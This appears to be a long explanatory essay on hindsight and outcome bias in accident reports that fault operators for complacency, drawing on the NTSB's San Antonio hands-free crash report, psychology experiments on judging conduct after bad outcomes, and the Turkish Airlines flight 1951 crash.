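# Hindsight and outcome bias in accident reports that cite operator complacency or inattention

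## How a report concludes that an operator should have noticed

When an automated system fails and the person watching it does not step in, accident investigators often conclude that the person was complacent or inattentive and should have noticed the problem in time. They have reached this finding about pilots and drivers, and hospital reviewers reach similar ones about doctors. The finding is sometimes right, but the people who make it already know how the event ended, and that knowledge can distort their judgement in two ways.

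On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free driving mode hit a Honda stopped in its lane on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the Ford's driver had "adequate opportunity to identify the hazard" and missed it because he was distracted and relied too much on the automation.

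### What an investigation report is for

The NTSB's report has a fixed order. It starts with the facts, which cover the vehicle, the road, the recorded data and the people. In the analysis, investigators rule out what they can (in San Antonio, this included the weather, the road and the Ford's mechanical condition), reconstruct the sequence of events and argue for an explanation. The conclusions consist of numbered findings and a formal statement of probable cause, to which the NTSB adds contributing factors, the conditions that helped to bring about the accident. Recommendations come last. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the NTSB's counterpart, lists much the same parts in *About investigation reports*.

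A "should have" in a report's analysis can become a statement of fact in its conclusions. In the San Antonio analysis, the NTSB wrote that the lighting, the clear line of sight and the Honda's own lights "should have provided" the driver with adequate opportunity to see the car and react. In the numbered finding, it wrote that he did not respond "despite having adequate opportunity". The statement of probable cause leaves out the opportunity and begins with "the driver's failure to respond". A reader who turns straight to the conclusions won't see that the NTSB inferred the driver's opportunity from what an attentive person would have seen.

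The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules for air accident investigations, makes prevention their sole objective (Uniting Aviation, *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*). Courts decide whether someone is responsible and what that person owes. The ATSB tells its investigators to consider instead whether it would be desirable for the person to act differently if a similar situation arose again, and the answer can be yes even when nobody was at fault.

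In 1983 a tribunal criticised the predecessor of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) for listing a pilot's action as the only cause of an accident and leaving out the other contributing factors. Partly in response, the agency switched to listing "significant factors", but its investigators generally wanted near certainty before they would include one. It is far easier to establish what a pilot did in the last minute than how a roster or a training syllabus contributed over the previous year, so the lists filled up with technical faults and pilots' actions. A strict standard of proof can therefore tilt a report towards the operator. The ATSB now needs only to find that a factor "probably" contributed, which *Investigation report terminology* defines as a likelihood of 66% or more. It also avoids the word "cause", because lawyers tie it to blame, and doesn't rank factors, because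 readers may take the ranking as a division of blame.

Such precautions may not work well outside the agency. The ATSB itself observes that legal proceedings and press coverage concentrate on whatever contributed to the accident. In both settings, a finding that the operator should have noticed will function as an accusation, whatever the investigators intended.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

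Hindsight bias is judging an event more foreseeable, or a signal more obvious, than it was before anyone knew the outcome. Outcome bias is judging a decision or action more harshly because it ended badly.

Suppose a technician oversees an automatic chlorine doser at a water plant. At three in the morning the reading dips for a few seconds. It has dipped a dozen times that month, always because of a dirty sensor, so she logs it and continues her round. This time the cause could be the sensor again, or the doser could have failed, in which case two hundred people fall ill. If the doser failed, a reviewer who thinks the dip was a clear sign of failure is showing hindsight bias. Another reviewer shows outcome bias if he accepts that the dip looked like all the others but still calls her careless, when he would not have criticized the same conduct had the sensor been at fault. Showing him the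 display exactly as she saw it would not obviously correct this bias, since he already accepts that the reading was ambiguous.

Psychologists have measured both effects in experiments. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) made them part of the groundwork for studying accidents. They held that knowing the outcome biases judgements about process, and that process and outcome are only loosely coupled, so sound decisions sometimes end badly and poor ones often end well. The outcome is still some evidence about the process, so someone who knew only that the technician's shift ended in mass poisoning would have some reason to suspect carelessness. But once the reviewer has a full record of what she saw and did, and it is the same on both nights, he learns nothing more from the poisoning about how careful she was.

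### Complacency and overreliance

Reports of this kind rely mainly on two definitions. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and others in aviation, defines complacency as a self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant, because they make an "unjustified assumption" that the system is working as it should. Gawron (2019) quotes this definition at the start of *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of the research for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The NTSB usually uses the word "overreliance", which a footnote in the San Antonio report defines as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for.

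NASA's definition describes a state of mind, while the NTSB's describes a way of behaving. To apply either, a reviewer needs an outside standard for one word, "unjustified" in NASA's and "properly" in the NTSB's. The NTSB's footnote also defines overreliance as the failure to monitor automation, or its use in the wrong place, whereas the paper it cites, Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), treats overreliance as something that can result in failures of monitoring. Under the footnote's definition, saying that a driver stopped watching the road because of overreliance comes close to repeating that he stopped watching, without giving a cause.

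Watching for rare failures is hard. People watching for infrequent events get worse at it over time, and *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) counts this decline among the most robust findings in attention research. Rarity itself also makes events harder to detect. The NTSB cites two studies that used very short clips of road scenes. In one, half the clips contained a hazard, and viewers could generally detect it from less than half a second of video. In the other, only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, and viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. Because the results come from separate studies and from laboratory clips rather than actual driving, the contrast is only a rough guide to what happens on a road.

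A driver whose car has handled many quiet stretches of highway also learns that such stretches need no help from him. In an experiment that Gawron describes, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Gawron also reports that Jones and Endsley analyzed 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 and found that failure to monitor was the biggest problem, and that the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Overreliance on automation was a separate and less common category.

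Temperament may matter too. Gawron describes a study of 40 undergraduates in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring an automated system for failures. But the complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as overlooking signposts, so it is unclear how much of the trait has to do with automation.

The NTSB calls people "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks" in the same report where it faults the San Antonio driver for monitoring badly. The two statements are compatible, since a task that is generally hard can be easy on a particular night, but faulting the driver requires evidence that it was easy that night.

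### Four questions behind "should have noticed"

"She should have noticed" contains a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The ATSB also defines a contributing factor with a counterfactual. A factor contributed if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have arisen. Lawyers call this the "but for" test.

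For a person whose job is to catch a machine's failures, the test is almost too easy to meet. Catching them is why the person is there, so nearly any accident with an automated system would have gone better if the overseer had noticed in time. The ATSB knows that the test can pick up irrelevant things. It gives the example of a train driver who arrives at work ten minutes late and whose delayed train then hits a bus at a crossing. Had the driver been punctual there would have been no collision, yet nobody learns anything about safety from the lateness. A missed signal needs a filter as well, and four questions can provide one:

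1. Was a signal present?
2. Could the operator perceive and understand it?
3. Would a reasonable rate of checking have caught it?
4. Would catching it have left time to act?

A single "no" defeats the finding, so investigators can be fairly sure of each of the four answers and still be much less sure of the finding. Suppose they are 90% sure of each "yes", taking the earlier answers as given. The probability that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.656, just short of the 66% that the ATSB means by "probably". At 80% each, it is 41%. The ATSB knowingly accepts a similar loss of certainty when it traces chains of factors. Its *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* explains that it judges each factor by its link to the next one, whereas inquiries into responsibility generally judge a factor against the accident itself. Going link by link is a good way to find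 things worth fixing, but a poor basis for telling someone that they should have prevented a death, because that claim requires the whole chain to hold.

Outcome knowledge is what the reviewer knows about how the event ended that the operator could not have known. It affects each of these answers. Investigators need it to decide where to look, but they go wrong when they assume the operator had it too.

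To show that a signal was present, a reviewer who knows what failed can search the record backwards for the earliest trace of the failure, and there usually is one. This search leaves out similar traces that led nowhere, like the technician's dozen harmless dips. It can also turn up traces that were stored in a data recorder but never shown to the operator.

Perceiving a signal is different from understanding it. A driver can see a car ahead at night without realizing that it has stopped. Research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, treats perception and understanding as separate levels, with the ability to project what will happen next as a third level above them. The reviewer already knows what the signal meant, and so overlooks that the operator had to work it out. To avoid this, investigators can reconstruct what the operator could see, hear and reasonably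 expect at each moment, without using knowledge of what came next.

Hindsight distorts judgements about how often an operator should have checked a display, and part of the distortion is arithmetical. The reviewer knows when the warning appeared and can see that one glance then would have caught it, but the operator did not know when it would appear. If a warning stays up for 10 seconds and a person looks at the display every 30 seconds, at times unrelated to the fault, the chance that a look coincides with the warning is 10/30. Someone who keeps perfectly to that schedule will miss two in three such warnings on average. Whether 30 seconds was a reasonable interval depends on what else the job demanded, how often the system failed and how much harm a failure could do. A reviewer has to settle that before working out which interval would have prevented the accident. Outcome bias probably does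 the most damage when reviewers decide whether the interval was reasonable, because that is a judgement of conduct, and almost any interval seems too long after a death.

A reviewer also has to consider how much time the operator had to act after understanding the signal, which may have been later than when it appeared. The operator then had to choose among several responses, while the reviewer already knows which one would have worked. If there was too little time, the operator may have been inattentive without affecting the outcome. The ATSB has a category, "other factor that increased risk", for conditions worth reporting that probably did not contribute or that investigators could not show to have contributed. If a driver was reading his email when nobody could have stopped in time, his inattention belongs in that category rather than in a statement of probable cause.

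Answering yes to all four questions still doesn't explain why the operator missed the signal, and some researchers doubt that "complacency" explains it. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could falsify it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to describe. Moray and Inagaki had objected in 2000 to inferring complacency from missed signals, since even an operator with the best possible monitoring strategy will miss some. Researchers such as Parasuraman and Manzey reply that complacency means checking less often than some standard requires, which experimenters can measure. For example, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* scores how people divide their attention in a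 flight simulation against the best possible strategy. By that measure, people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently. Accident investigators often have less data. In three earlier crashes of partly automated cars, the NTSB took the lack of any response to an obvious hazard as evidence that the driver had disengaged.

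## Experiments on judging conduct after a bad outcome

To test whether an outcome affects how people judge conduct, psychologists write one account of what a person knew and did, then add a good ending to some copies and a bad ending to others. They assign the copies to readers at random and compare the readers' judgements. With enough readers, a clear difference must come from the ending. Accident investigators cannot rerun a real crash with a harmless ending to see whether they would still call the driver inattentive.

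### How foreseeable an event seems afterwards

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) describes experiments, first published in 1975, in which students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war ended, and each group got a different ending, so most of them learned something false. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, given the account. Students told no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, and students told the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students told that an ending had happened gave it a higher average probability than students told no ending. The average difference was 10.8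 percentage points.

He also asked the students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the account was to the result. Students who thought the British had won rated the fact that British officers had learned caution "only after sharp reverses" at 5.78, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. A reviewer who searches a cockpit recording for the signal that the pilots missed is judging the relevance of facts in much the same way.

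But an investigator who says that an operator should have noticed is judging how things looked to someone who didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff ran two further experiments that come closer to this kind of judgment. In the first, he told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had not been told. In the second, he asked another class to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Guesses from those who knew an outcome were 8.7 points higher than guesses from those who did not. Neither figure differs significantly from the original 10.8, so trying to set the outcome aside made little difference.

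People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) had students estimate the probabilities of possible events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months after the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. About three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The proportion was 67% when students recalled their forecasts two weeks after making them and 84% after three to six months. An operator who says months after a crash that he had sensed something was wrong may be reporting a memory that the crash has altered.

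Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, they found an effect of d = 0.60, meaning the two groups' average judgements were 0.60 standard deviations apart. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Their pooled effect across all comparisons was 0.12. The third replication listed also failed, but its title and wording are nearly the same as the Brazilian study's, and it may rest on the same data. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 hindsight bias studies by Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues found an average effect of 0.39. Hindsight bias is therefore probably real but moderate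 in size, and it does not appear with every text and every group of readers.

### The same decision with a different ending

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly how risky it was. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

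Twenty students rated the physician's thinking on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs in the experiment, the gap was 0.70. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably narrowed the gap.

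Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said it should not, but their ratings still favoured the decisions that had succeeded. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people and showed each of them only one version, which is closer to the position of a real reviewer, who sees only one outcome. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). The effect was smaller when the patient himself made the decision (d = 0.77).

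Most of these participants, however, thought the outcome should count, and their average answer to that question was above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 people leaned the other way, and they showed the effect too (d = 0.64). So most people who rate a decision lower because it turned out badly are applying a standard they believe in. A manager who tells a review panel to judge the decision and ignore the result may be asking its members to change their minds about what makes a decision good, which is harder than concentrating.

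Neither the original experiment nor the replication included people who rated the decision without learning any outcome. The gap could therefore come from harshness after a death, generosity after a success, or both. If generosity explains much of it, part of the problem is that nobody criticises careless shifts that end without an accident.

### Reviewers with professional experience

In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney had 112 practising anaesthetists judge the care in 21 cases of injury under anaesthesia. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings of "appropriate" care fell by 31 percentage points when a permanent injury replaced a temporary one.

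More than thirty years later, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found a similar effect among 62 Dutch doctors who supervise trainee general practitioners and had almost 20 years of medical experience on average. Each read six cases in which a trainee settled on one diagnosis and overlooked another. In one case, a patient is short of breath, and the trainee prescribes antibiotics for pneumonia without considering or testing for a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version of the case and gets worse in the other because he did have a clot.

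Trainees averaged 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when he did not. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average mark was a pass only when the patient recovered. The lower mark may be fairer, since the trainee had missed a dangerous possibility in both versions. Removing the outcome from a review would make the marks more consistent, but not necessarily higher.

The supervisors also wrote comments, making 2.35 negative points per case after a bad ending and 1.80 after a good one. Yet 97% of all their comments, positive and negative, were about the trainee's reasoning, and hardly any mentioned the result. Someone who read only the comments could not tell that the ending had prompted some of the criticism. The outcome may also have prompted some of the criticism in an accident report, even if all of it is about conduct.

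Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, came closer still to accident investigation. Their participants all read about the same three hospital incidents, which involved a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, along with the findings of an investigation into each, including the contributing factors. The 212 participants, recruited through Twitter/X, were 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety or incident investigation. For each participant, one incident ended with little or no harm, one with severe harm and one with death, and the researchers varied which incident had which outcome.

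Participants rated from 1 to 5 how responsible the staff were for causing the incident, how avoidable it was and how important it was to investigate. They could then choose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive.

| | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility (1–5) | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability (1–5) | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating (1–5) | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
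| Public choosing a punitive recommendation | 25.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% |
| Healthcare staff choosing one | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Experts choosing one | 14.6% | 12.2% | 24.4% |

Ratings of staff responsibility rose by about a quarter of a point between the mildest outcome and the worst, a small but statistically reliable effect. Members of the public rated staff 0.85 points more responsible than experts with a clinical background did, so in this experiment the rater's background affected the rating more than the patient's outcome did.

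Of the three ratings, avoidability is the closest to "should have noticed", and it did not change with the severity of the harm. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may have raised all the avoidability ratings, because every participant knew that something had gone wrong. They did not test this, and the incidents may simply have been avoidable. The experiment does show that participants assigned more responsibility after a death, although they rated the events as equally avoidable.

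Across all three groups, 40 people chose a punitive recommendation when there was little or no harm, and 62 did so when the patient died. Among the experts, the number rose from six (14.6%) to ten (24.4%). Even if no expert switched in the opposite direction, four switchers would all move the same way by chance one time in eight. The expert result is therefore only suggestive, although the other two groups moved in the same direction. A score for how far each person's recommendations aimed at the system instead of at individuals, on a scale from −1 to 3, fell from 2.04 to 1.96, not a significant change.

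Operators also judge their machines by results. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people identify pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. After bad advice, people's trust in the aid fell further if their final answer was wrong than if they had got it right anyway. An overseer may therefore learn little from an automation error that does no damage. A reviewer who later finds a series of such errors in the log may see them as warnings the overseer ignored.

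### When an outcome is evidence about conduct

Some philosophers think psychologists have been too quick to call all this bias. Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019) that it is often rational to think an event was more foreseeable once you know it happened. The event is evidence about what information was available beforehand and how strongly that information pointed to it. People can't be certain they weighed that information correctly, and if the event occurred, they are more likely to have underestimated its probability than overestimated it. Fischhoff similarly conceded in 1975 that a judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars can properly put the probability of a Gurkha victory above 50% after they win a fifth war.

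Baron and Hershey concede that a reviewer who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can learn something about it from the result. The result is especially useful when the reviewer has little other evidence, or when the decision maker has a motive to mislead. A driver who says after a crash that he was watching the road has such a motive.

A reviewer can calculate how much an accident should raise the suspicion of carelessness. Suppose that 20% of operators are careless, that a careful operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in a given year, and that carelessness doubles this to 2 in 1,000. Among 100,000 operators, the 80,000 careful ones will have about 80 accidents that year and the 20,000 careless ones about 40. A reviewer who knows only that an operator had an accident is therefore right to raise the probability of carelessness from 20% to 33% (40 of 120), but there is still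 a two in three chance that the operator was careful.

The probability that an operator who had an accident was careless depends on how much carelessness raises the risk. The reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that an operator is careless and multiplies them by the ratio of a careless operator's accident risk to a careful one's. If carelessness doubles the risk, the odds become 1 to 2. It would have to quadruple the risk for the odds to be even. If it multiplied the risk by ten, the careless operators would have 200 accidents and the careful ones would still have 80, so 71% of the operators with accidents would be careless. Someone who treats an accident as strong evidence of carelessness is assuming a large ratio and should be able to explain where that ratio comes from.

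As with the technician at the water plant, the outcome adds no evidence about the operator's conduct once there is a full record of it. Suppose "careless" means looking at the display every two minutes instead of every 30 seconds, and an eye-tracking log shows that this operator looked every 30 seconds until the accident. The ratio in the odds calculation is then 1, so the accident doesn't change the odds that she was careless. If the log covers only half of the shift, or records when she signed in but not where she looked, the outcome is still some evidence about the part that nobody recorded.

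Hedden's argument about weighing the evidence still applies when the log is complete, because the accident might show that checking every 30 seconds is riskier than anyone thought. But the effect is small. Suppose the reviewer had thought it equally likely that this interval carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 2 in 1,000, an average of 1.5. After one accident, the higher figure is twice as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to about 1.67. It makes sense to use the new estimate to decide how often operators should check in future, but it would be unfair to use it against this operator, who had to choose her interval without knowing about the accident. Hedden could reply that the accident also bears on what the operator's evidence supported all along, but it does so only slightly, and not enough to turn reasonable conduct into negligence.

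The experiments differ in how well they withstand this objection. A medical vignette always leaves something out, and a reader who learns that the patient died may suspect that he looked sicker than the text suggests. To avoid this problem, Baron and Hershey also ran an experiment with gambles. In one case, a man chooses between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel, and the reader knows everything he knows. When he took the gamble, 40 participants rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. Over four such pairs, the average gap was 9.9 points. The result of a fair spin is not evidence of how well a person thought, so the objection cannot justify the gap. Participants also gave lower ratings to people who had chosen the safer option if the gamble they turned down would have paid off.

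The experiment on Nixon's visits is the best answer to Hedden on hindsight bias, because a student who wrote 30% before the visit and remembers writing 50% is mistaken, whatever probability the evidence supported. Some of the shift that Fischhoff found in 1975 may have been reasonable, since nobody can say what the correct probability of a British victory over the Gurkhas was.

Baron and Hershey also mention reasons to punish people more severely for worse results. It is usually hard to establish what someone knew, and a simple rule sets a clear precedent. These reasons matter to a court or an employer, but they do not help an investigator decide whether a pilot could have seen a warning.

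### From short experiments to long investigations

None of these experiments tested a professional team like those that investigate fatal crashes. Such a team can work for months with recorded data and interviews, and its members have to defend their draft to colleagues. In a vignette study, one person reads a page or two written by someone else and answers within minutes, with nothing at stake. Lea and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but add from their own experience of hospitals that a single lead investigator probably does most of the analysis even when the report credits a team.

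A long investigation could plausibly reduce the effect, because a fuller record of what the operator did leaves less to infer from the outcome. It could also make the effect worse, because investigators choose which facts to look for, whereas the facts in a vignette are fixed in advance. Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts were relevant once they knew the outcome. Lea and colleagues argue that small biases may add up over the course of an investigation, from the decision to open it to the choice of recommendations, but nobody has measured the total.

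Group discussion does not always prevent hindsight bias. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, describe a typical debriefing after a medical simulation in which a patient's blood pressure drops a little, recovers and then collapses, and his heart stops. In the debriefing, the medical student in charge says that he should have called for help much earlier. The instructor agrees, and other students say that they will do so in future. Nobody asks how he could have known that a mild drop would end in cardiac arrest, or what would have gone undone if he had sent the nursing student, the only other person in the room, to get help. Motavalli and Nestel base this description on their teaching experience and did not measure the effect. They also report experimental evidence that watching a video of past events increases hindsight bias, perhaps because the video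 runs continuously to the outcome. Crash investigators often have this kind of footage.

Aiyer and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the laboratory. Lefgren, Platt and Price found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they could learn very little from it. Coaches are experienced and have strong reasons to get such decisions right, but these coaches were revising plans, not judging whether someone had been negligent.

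Real investigations also cover a different mix of cases than the experiments do. In the ratings that Lea and colleagues collected, the severity of the outcome had its largest effect on the importance of investigating, which rose from 4.09 with little or no harm to 4.73 after a death. Agencies with the same priorities will have detailed files on drivers who looked away and killed someone, but very little on drivers who looked away for just as long and got home safely. An investigator who wants to know whether a lapse was unusual has to find the drivers who got home safely first.

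## Turkish Airlines flight 1951, 2009

On February 25, 2009, a Boeing 737-800 arriving from Istanbul stalled on its approach to Amsterdam and crashed into a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. A false altitude reading had caused the automation to cut the engines to idle, and for 24 seconds none of the pilots reacted while the airspeed fell below the value they had selected. Accident investigators often don't know how other people handled the same failure, but in this case they knew that the fault had also occurred in this aircraft on each of the two previous days and that both crews had landed safely.

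### How a false altitude led to a stall

A radio altimeter measures height by timing a radio signal that bounces off the ground. The 737-800 has two. On flight 1951 the right altimeter worked. It supplied the first officer's display and the autopilot that was steering the aircraft. The left altimeter supplied the captain's display and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet. Its computer marked this value as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch to the right altimeter.

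The autothrottle has a landing mode called "retard flare", which pulls the thrust levers back to idle just before the wheels touch the runway. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), this mode engages when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed and the autopilot is not holding an altitude. Just after 10:24 a.m., every condition except the last was met, because the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet. When the crew then set the autopilot to descend, the autothrottle pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

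The crew had a good reason to descend then. Aircraft landing on instruments follow a glide path, a radio signal that slopes down to the runway at about three degrees. They normally fly level until they meet it from below, which at 2,000 feet happens 6.2 nautical miles from the runway. Air traffic control had turned flight 1951 in closer than that, so it lined up with the runway at 5.5 miles, already about 170 feet above the glide path. The crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute to reach the glide path, and they also had to slow down for landing. A 737 can do both at once only with its engines at or near idle, so the thrust was what the crew wanted, although they didn't know what had reduced it.

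The aircraft met the glide path at about 1,300 feet. A working autothrottle would have added thrust once the aircraft slowed to the selected speed, but this one kept the thrust at idle. The autopilot kept following the glide path and raised the nose to maintain lift as the aircraft slowed. Lift depends on the square of the airspeed, so a wing held at the same angle to the air produces about 1.8 times as much lift at 144 knots as at 107 knots ((144/107)² ≈ 1.8). To make up the difference at the lower speed, the wing has to meet the air at a steeper angle. Beyond a certain angle, the air no longer follows the wing, most of the lift disappears and the aircraft stalls.

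Three pilots were in the cockpit. The captain was instructing the first officer, who was flying. The first officer had flown 4,000 hours in the Turkish Air Force, but this was only his 17th supervised airline flight. A "safety pilot" sat behind them to watch for anything they missed, as Turkish Airlines required for a trainee's first 20 flights. The timeline below counts from 10:24:14, when the autothrottle went to idle. It combines the Board's figures with those in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study of the pilots' work that the Board commissioned from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker.

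| Seconds | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 168 | The descent begins and thrust goes to idle. The selected speed is 160. |
| 22 | – | – | The safety pilot says there is a radio altimeter failure. The captain says okay. |
| 32 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft meets the glide path. |
| 50 | 1,000 | 160 | The captain calls out 1,000 feet. |
| 56 | 900 | 158 | The crew extends the flaps fully, then selects 144 knots. |
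| 69 | 750 | 144 | The airspeed drops below the selected value during the landing checklist. |
| about 90 | just under 500 | 110 | The safety pilot tells the cabin crew to take their seats. |
| 93 | 460 | 107 | The stall warning shakes the control columns. |
| 96 | – | – | A pilot switches off the autothrottle, with the levers still at idle. |
| 102 | about 350 | – | A pilot pushes the levers fully forward, but the aircraft has already stalled. |
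| 108 | 0 | – | The recording ends. |

The stall warning comes before a stall, and the Dutch Safety Board concluded that the aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had responded correctly at once. The first officer pushed the thrust levers and the control column forward. Then the captain took over, the first officer apparently let go, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust. Boeing estimated that a fully stalled 737 needs 500 to 800 feet to recover, according to *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009* in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary.

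### Two accounts of the same approach

The Dutch Safety Board attributed the accident to a "convergence of circumstances", including the altimeter, the tight turn, the extra work of a training flight, Boeing's failure to warn pilots about the fault and the years a captain could go without practising recovery from a near-stall. But the Board also said the airspeed had reached stalling speed because of "a failure of monitoring". *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, quotes the Board's explanation that all three pilots were busy with the checklist and "no one was engaged in the primary task" of watching the flight path and airspeed.

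The Board also found that the crew should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet. Turkish Airlines, like most airlines, required the aircraft to be fully ready for landing by that height when visibility was poor, with the landing checklist complete. Otherwise the crew had to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. When the captain called out 1,000 feet, the crew had not started the checklist.

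Dekker called the accident an automation surprise, which is researchers' term for automation doing something that its operators did not directly command and did not expect. Operators usually discover it because the aircraft starts to behave strangely. For about 70 seconds, flight 1951 slowed down and descended as the crew intended. After that, the pilots had to notice that the speed had not stopped falling and the autothrottle had not changed mode, as they should have. Dekker cites research showing that people are bad at detecting such "non-events". He says that this second phase lasted 30 seconds, but it lasted 24 by the flight recorder's clock.

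The two accounts overlap more than these summaries suggest. The Dutch Safety Board also used the term "automation surprise" and said nobody could have expected the crew to work out what the altimeter fault meant. It found that the cockpit indications were not enough to ensure that a crew would notice the loss of speed early, and it asked Boeing and the regulators to consider an audible low-speed warning. None of its 11 recommendations was for pilots to watch their airspeed more closely.

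The Board and Dekker disagree about how to treat the crew's omissions. The Board listed where the crew departed from procedures. Dekker accepted that questions such as "why didn't they go around?" can help other pilots prepare, but argued that they cannot explain what this crew did. Saying that someone failed to monitor the airspeed identifies what was missing, but investigators still need to find out what the pilots were attending to and why.

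### How to reconstruct what the crew knew

Dekker had set out a method for this in a 2002 paper, *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*. The aim is to recover the operators' information environment, or what they could see, hear and reasonably expect at the time. His report on flight 1951 distinguishes between data that were available, because they were physically present somewhere in the cockpit, and data that were observable, given the design of the displays and everything else the pilots had to do. In outline, an investigator can proceed like this:

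1. Lay out the timeline from the recordings and divide it into short stretches.
2. For each stretch, list what the equipment displayed or sounded, including things that turned out not to matter.
3. Mark what the operators would have expected at that moment, given their training and what had just happened.
4. Ask why their actions made sense to them then.

When the engines went to idle, the captain's display showed −8 feet in the normal colour, with no failure flag, while the first officer's showed the correct height. At the top of both screens, the label for the autothrottle's mode changed to "RETARD" instead of the usual "MCP SPD", which means that the autothrottle is holding the speed selected on the control panel. Two guidance bars disappeared from the captain's screen, one after the other. The Dutch Safety Board found that "RETARD" was the only odd indication during the approach that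 pointed to the wrong autothrottle mode.

The pilots had reasons to find the word "RETARD" unremarkable. They wanted the thrust levers to retard. The 737 also has an ordinary descent mode with the same label, and Dekker points out that this crew had used it five minutes earlier. According to the pilots' manual, "RETARD" is followed by another mode that protects against low speed, but the manual does not mention that the landing mode offers no such protection.

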